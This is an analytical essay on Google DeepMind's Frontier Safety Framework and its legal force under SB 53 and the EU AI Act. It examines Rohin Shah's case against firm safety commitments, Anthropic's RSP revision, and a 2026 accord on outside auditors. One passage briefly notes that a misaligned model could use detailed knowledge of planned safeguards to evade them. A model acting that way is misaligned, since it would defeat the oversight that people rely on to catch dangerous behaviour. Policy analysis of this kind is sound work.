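Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a large developer of frontier models must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Google meets the law's tests of size and computing power, and the GovAI reviewer noted that it does not appear to have written a separate compliance document, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. The FSF therefore seems to be the framework that Google must follow under the law.

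SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release would probably break this rule. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but Google would find it hard to describe a public release that way.

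The duty to comply is only as strict as the framework's wording. If Google writes that it "may" take a step, it complies whether or not it does so. It can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. Stein-Perlman's complaint about vague language therefore matters more than it did in 2024, because precise language now carries much more legal risk for the company than vague language does.

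European Union law binds companies to their frameworks less directly. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not itself oblige a company to follow a framework it has published. That duty comes from the EU's code of practice for such models, whose safety chapter commits signatories to write a framework and implement it. Google signed the code voluntarily and can use it to show that it complies with the Act. If Google ignored its framework, it would lose that evidence and have to prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's requirements for these models in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

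## Shah's case against safety commitments, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 Shah attributed the missing commitments to the early stage of the science. By the end of 2025 he was arguing against firm safety commitments by AI companies in general. He made this case in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. The interview was recorded on 4 December 2025 and released in mid-2026. Shah stressed that the opinions were his own and not those of Google or Google DeepMind.

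### Two objections to promises

Shah uses "commitment" strictly, to mean that a company writes down an action it will take and says it won't change its mind. He compared this to tying yourself to the mast, as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

Shah objects to safety commitments partly because the best action changes as research advances. His example was pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted developers to add more writing about AI alignment to that text, such as research papers and LessWrong posts. A model trained on more of it would learn more about alignment and could help more with the research.

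Shah said that researchers had since come to nearly the opposite view and would now rather filter such writing out. A model that reads about malicious AIs may learn to act like one, and a misaligned model could use detailed knowledge of the planned safeguards to evade them. A company that had committed to following the earlier advice would now be doing something its own safety researchers thought harmful.

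The example is good, but like the argument from early science, it weakens the case for promising particular techniques much more than the case for promising to keep testing.

Shah's bigger objection was that promises don't bind companies. If a company commits to something in a blog post and later wants to get out of it, he said, it "totally will just be able to do that".

These two objections are in tension. If a company can drop a promise whenever it likes, a bad promise does little lasting harm, because the company can announce that it has changed its mind about the training data. If dropping a promise would make the company look unreliable, it has a reason to keep good promises too, and making them achieves something. Shah could answer that companies will drop only the promises that are hard to keep. That may be true, but it depends on how companies behave, and the best evidence on that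 comes from Anthropic.

### What happened to Anthropic's promises

Shah cited Anthropic's RSP, the first version of which often used the word "commit". He recalled, without remembering the details, that later versions had replaced much of this with weaker wording. He thought the strong language had been a mistake and that removing it probably made Anthropic more effective, including at safety. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, less than three months after the recording. Wiblin added a note to the episode saying that this version mostly dropped the term "commitment", for reasons related to Shah's.

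Anthropic had previously matched each capability threshold with required safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. In the new version, it turned that scheme into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models, including those it uses only internally, and a Roadmap of safety goals. It would try hard to reach these goals but would no longer delay its models until it had.

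The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite explained the reasons in a personal post on the day of release. The higher thresholds seemed to require Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and the employee saw no plausible way to build such security by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Some rivals would have treated a pause by Anthropic alone as an opportunity. The prospect of a pause also created enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities. The employee had felt this pressure but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

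That supports Shah's case with a point he did not make in the interview. A safety commitment can do harm before anyone breaks it if it gives a company's own risk assessors an incentive to find no risk.

But the same account counts against his claim that promises don't work. The employee believed that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on some dangerous subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons, better than they would have without something like the RSP. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters that were cheap to run into the production systems, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and outside partners who also served the models had to run the same filters. A public goal with the leadership's support got people to do this. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the protections for ASL-3, because it could no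 longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

None of this required an unbreakable promise. Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee had expected such policies to work because a company will go to some trouble to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard it has publicly associated with safety. Shah was right that Anthropic had not bound itself irrevocably, but that doesn't mean its promises achieved nothing. The evidence is only one insider's judgement, and the employee was unsure whether the work on jailbreaks had been worth the effort.

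### Whether Google's words are more reliable

Shah also defended the first FSF. He acknowledged the criticism that it was weak and never used the word "commit", but he thought it gave the public a much more accurate idea of what Google was actually going to do. He described Google as "very paranoid" about commitments and about anything else it says it is doing, because it asks itself whether it is ready to keep doing it. For that reason, he finds Google's words easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

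The comparison with Anthropic has some merit. Someone who took the early RSP at face value would have expected Anthropic to pause, alone if necessary, when its safeguards fell behind. The employee who led the policy's rewrite accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A reader of the FSF could not have formed such a firm impression.

Google's own record is harder to judge, because the company made few statements that outsiders could check. The most specific was its testing schedule. Version 2.0 dropped that schedule and weakened the wording on pausing, around the time Google DeepMind had aimed to have the first version fully in place. Google broke no promise, because the schedule and the date were only aims. But Shah's claim was about accuracy, and on these points the first version of the FSF was a poor guide even to what the second version would say.

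Google made explicit promises at Seoul. In the later dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best defence was that the pledge was loosely worded. This suggests that Google's caution about its words does not guarantee that outsiders will know what to expect, though one contested case does not show that Google is less reliable than its rivals.

Shah may well be right about the caution, which he can observe from inside. But a noncommittal statement avoids being wrong by telling readers little. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that readers could not work out from the FSF what Google would do when a test came back positive, and the document's accuracy about the little it covered does not answer that complaint.

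### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin gave Shah several reasons for companies to make promises. A company may want to protect itself against future temptation. It may also want to tell others what it will do, which makes coordination easier and could weaken the race between companies. Outsiders also need something specific to press for, because it is hard to campaign for a company to do whatever turns out to be right.

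Shah replied to all of these together, saying that it wouldn't work and that he doubted it would make sense even if it did. He did not address coordination separately. Later, while discussing a possible limit on how much reasoning a model can do that its overseers can't see, he said he generally preferred industry standards to companies acting alone, because standards are more stable. This only partly answers the point about coordination, because unless a government enforces the standard, each company still has to rely on the others' word that they will keep to it.

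Wiblin then suggested promises that should remain sensible however the research turns out, such as publishing the information a good scorecard needs or giving access to any outside auditor who meets reasonable requirements. Shah thought these were better but could still imagine them backfiring. Google tests whether its models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and much of the information involved is dangerous. Many outside evaluators probably have weaker information security than Google. Sharing more also makes a company's algorithmic advances more likely to leak, which matters to anyone who worries about a race.

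The worry about security is reasonable, but Wiblin's wording already allowed for it, because a company could require auditors to have good information security. Shah admitted that some promises of this kind seemed obviously good, but he would still rather judge companies by what they do.

Audits only work if the company gives auditors access. A company that can drop any promise it likes can also stop cooperating with its auditors. Shah's alternative therefore needs something more binding than a promise, such as a contract or a law, and he was unsure whether audits were achievable in the current political climate.

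Shah had a low opinion of written rules in general. He argued that people write a rule before they have seen the evidence, and that it cannot adapt afterwards. In his view, clever people with a reason to get round a rule will do so, unless it is so strict that it imposes huge burdens. Wiblin summed this up as "personnel is policy". Shah mostly agreed, but added that the wise and well-motivated people needed could be outside auditors rather than company employees.

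### Audits and scorecards

Shah wants outside experts to spend a long time studying a company's practices and then publish what they find, probably with some redactions. He thinks good decisions about AI depend on many particular facts, which a few well-informed people can learn but the general public cannot. Outside experts would also lack some of the biases that affect a company's own staff. Wiblin compared them to central bank officials, who go through commercial banks' books and constantly talk to the banks about emerging risks. Shah said this was almost exactly the model he would want.

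A dispute over Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released shortly before the interview, shows why audits might help. Mowshowitz had criticised its safety report, and Wiblin passed on some of his complaints. Google had reported that the model solved 11 of 12 challenges in one test of hacking skills. Google gave no figures for a second test, although that test was important to its conclusion that the model had not reached the cyber CCL.

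Shah said the second test was robust enough to rule out the CCL but still partly under construction, so he didn't want to publish details that would soon change. Wiblin said a cynic would find this awfully convenient. Shah answered that the report was mainly meant to record Google's formal decision that the model was safe, and that letting outsiders check the work was a lesser aim. An auditor who could see individual examples and how Google had graded them would learn far more than a reader who saw only a score.

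This is a strong argument for auditors. Until Google has them, it is also a reason to be cautious about the company's conclusions, because the public had to trust Google on an important part of the cyber decision.

As a fallback, Shah suggested safety scorecards. His favourite was AI Lab Watch, a project by Stein-Perlman, who had called the Frontier Safety Framework weak. Shah praised Stein-Perlman's "incredible attention to detail" and said he believed at least some of the scorecard's conclusions, which was not usually true of other scorecards. He said this kind of work would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers. He was not sure that AI Lab Watch was useful yet, but he thought companies might compete to be at the top if they came to accept it as legitimate.

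Stein-Perlman based his scorecard on companies' published policies, model cards and safety reports, so he would have less to go on if Google treated its reports mainly as announcements. Shah answered that Google DeepMind puts the details in research papers. When he asked policy specialists what they used the reports for, some said the details about testing were helpful, but they had usually not heard of the paper that gave more of them. He conceded that a paper can come out long after the company has started relying on a test.

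Wiblin also suggested that people read today's reports as a sign of how a company will behave once its models are really dangerous. Shah said he would refuse requests that only let a company signal its allegiance to people worried about catastrophic risk. He feared that companies would boast of spending 1,000 hours studying a model when they had ignored the results. He preferred to be judged on work that matters for safety, such as testing for misuse and misalignment, telling governments the results and planning for later problems.

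### The advisory role of Shah's team

Listeners of 80,000 Hours most often asked whether Shah's team could veto the training or release of a dangerous model. It cannot; Shah said its role is advisory, and if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. Shah would take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agreed, she would escalate it with a recommendation not to launch. Shah disliked the question because it treated the safety team and the company as opponents, and he saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

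Shah thought outsiders would do better to think of AI companies as apathetic than as hostile. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly interfere with others. He said the company does care about safety but can only do a few things for it at a time.

If that is right, it weakens Shah's case against promises. A safety team that can only advise, in a company with room for only a few safety projects, has a lot to gain from a public promise that makes its project one of them. The Anthropic employee described roughly this with the jailbreak filters. Such a promise can help by making other teams slower to say no, even if it doesn't bind the chief executive.

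### Readers' responses and Google's auditors

After a user posted the transcript on LessWrong, commenters discussed Shah's optimism about alignment. One thought his own premises should worry him more, because if today's models are limited and future ones will have to work very differently, much of today's safety work may not carry over. Another pointed to Shah's statement that his team plans between three months and five years ahead, and inferred that he saw the later dangers as too distant to justify commitments now.

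That reading is generous, but Shah didn't give that reason, and his objections would apply equally to a danger expected next year. He did say that if Google DeepMind was unprepared for a coming problem, it would "possibly" slow down, pause or talk to governments, which is the kind of hedged wording that critics objected to in the first FSF.

Google has since agreed to outside auditors, though the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding. It already let outsiders test some of its models, but that is a narrower task than checking whether the company's safeguards and procedures work. On 29 September 2026 Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with President Trump and executives of five other technology companies. According to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super intelligence accord*, the companies are to have independent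 auditors or evaluators assess whether their safety controls work as intended, and a committee of each company's board is to receive the findings. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, noted that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

The companies met government officials on 3 December to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The newspaper did not name an auditor for Google or say that Google had hired one.

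Shah had asked for auditors with good access who publish at least a redacted report. In Mint's account of the accord, the findings go to the board, with no mention of publication, so Google could perhaps comply without the public learning anything. The accord, subtitled a "Joint Commitment", is also the sort of promise Shah distrusts, because any of the companies could abandon it. But it has a deadline, and if Google has no auditor by the new year, critics will be able to show that it missed it.
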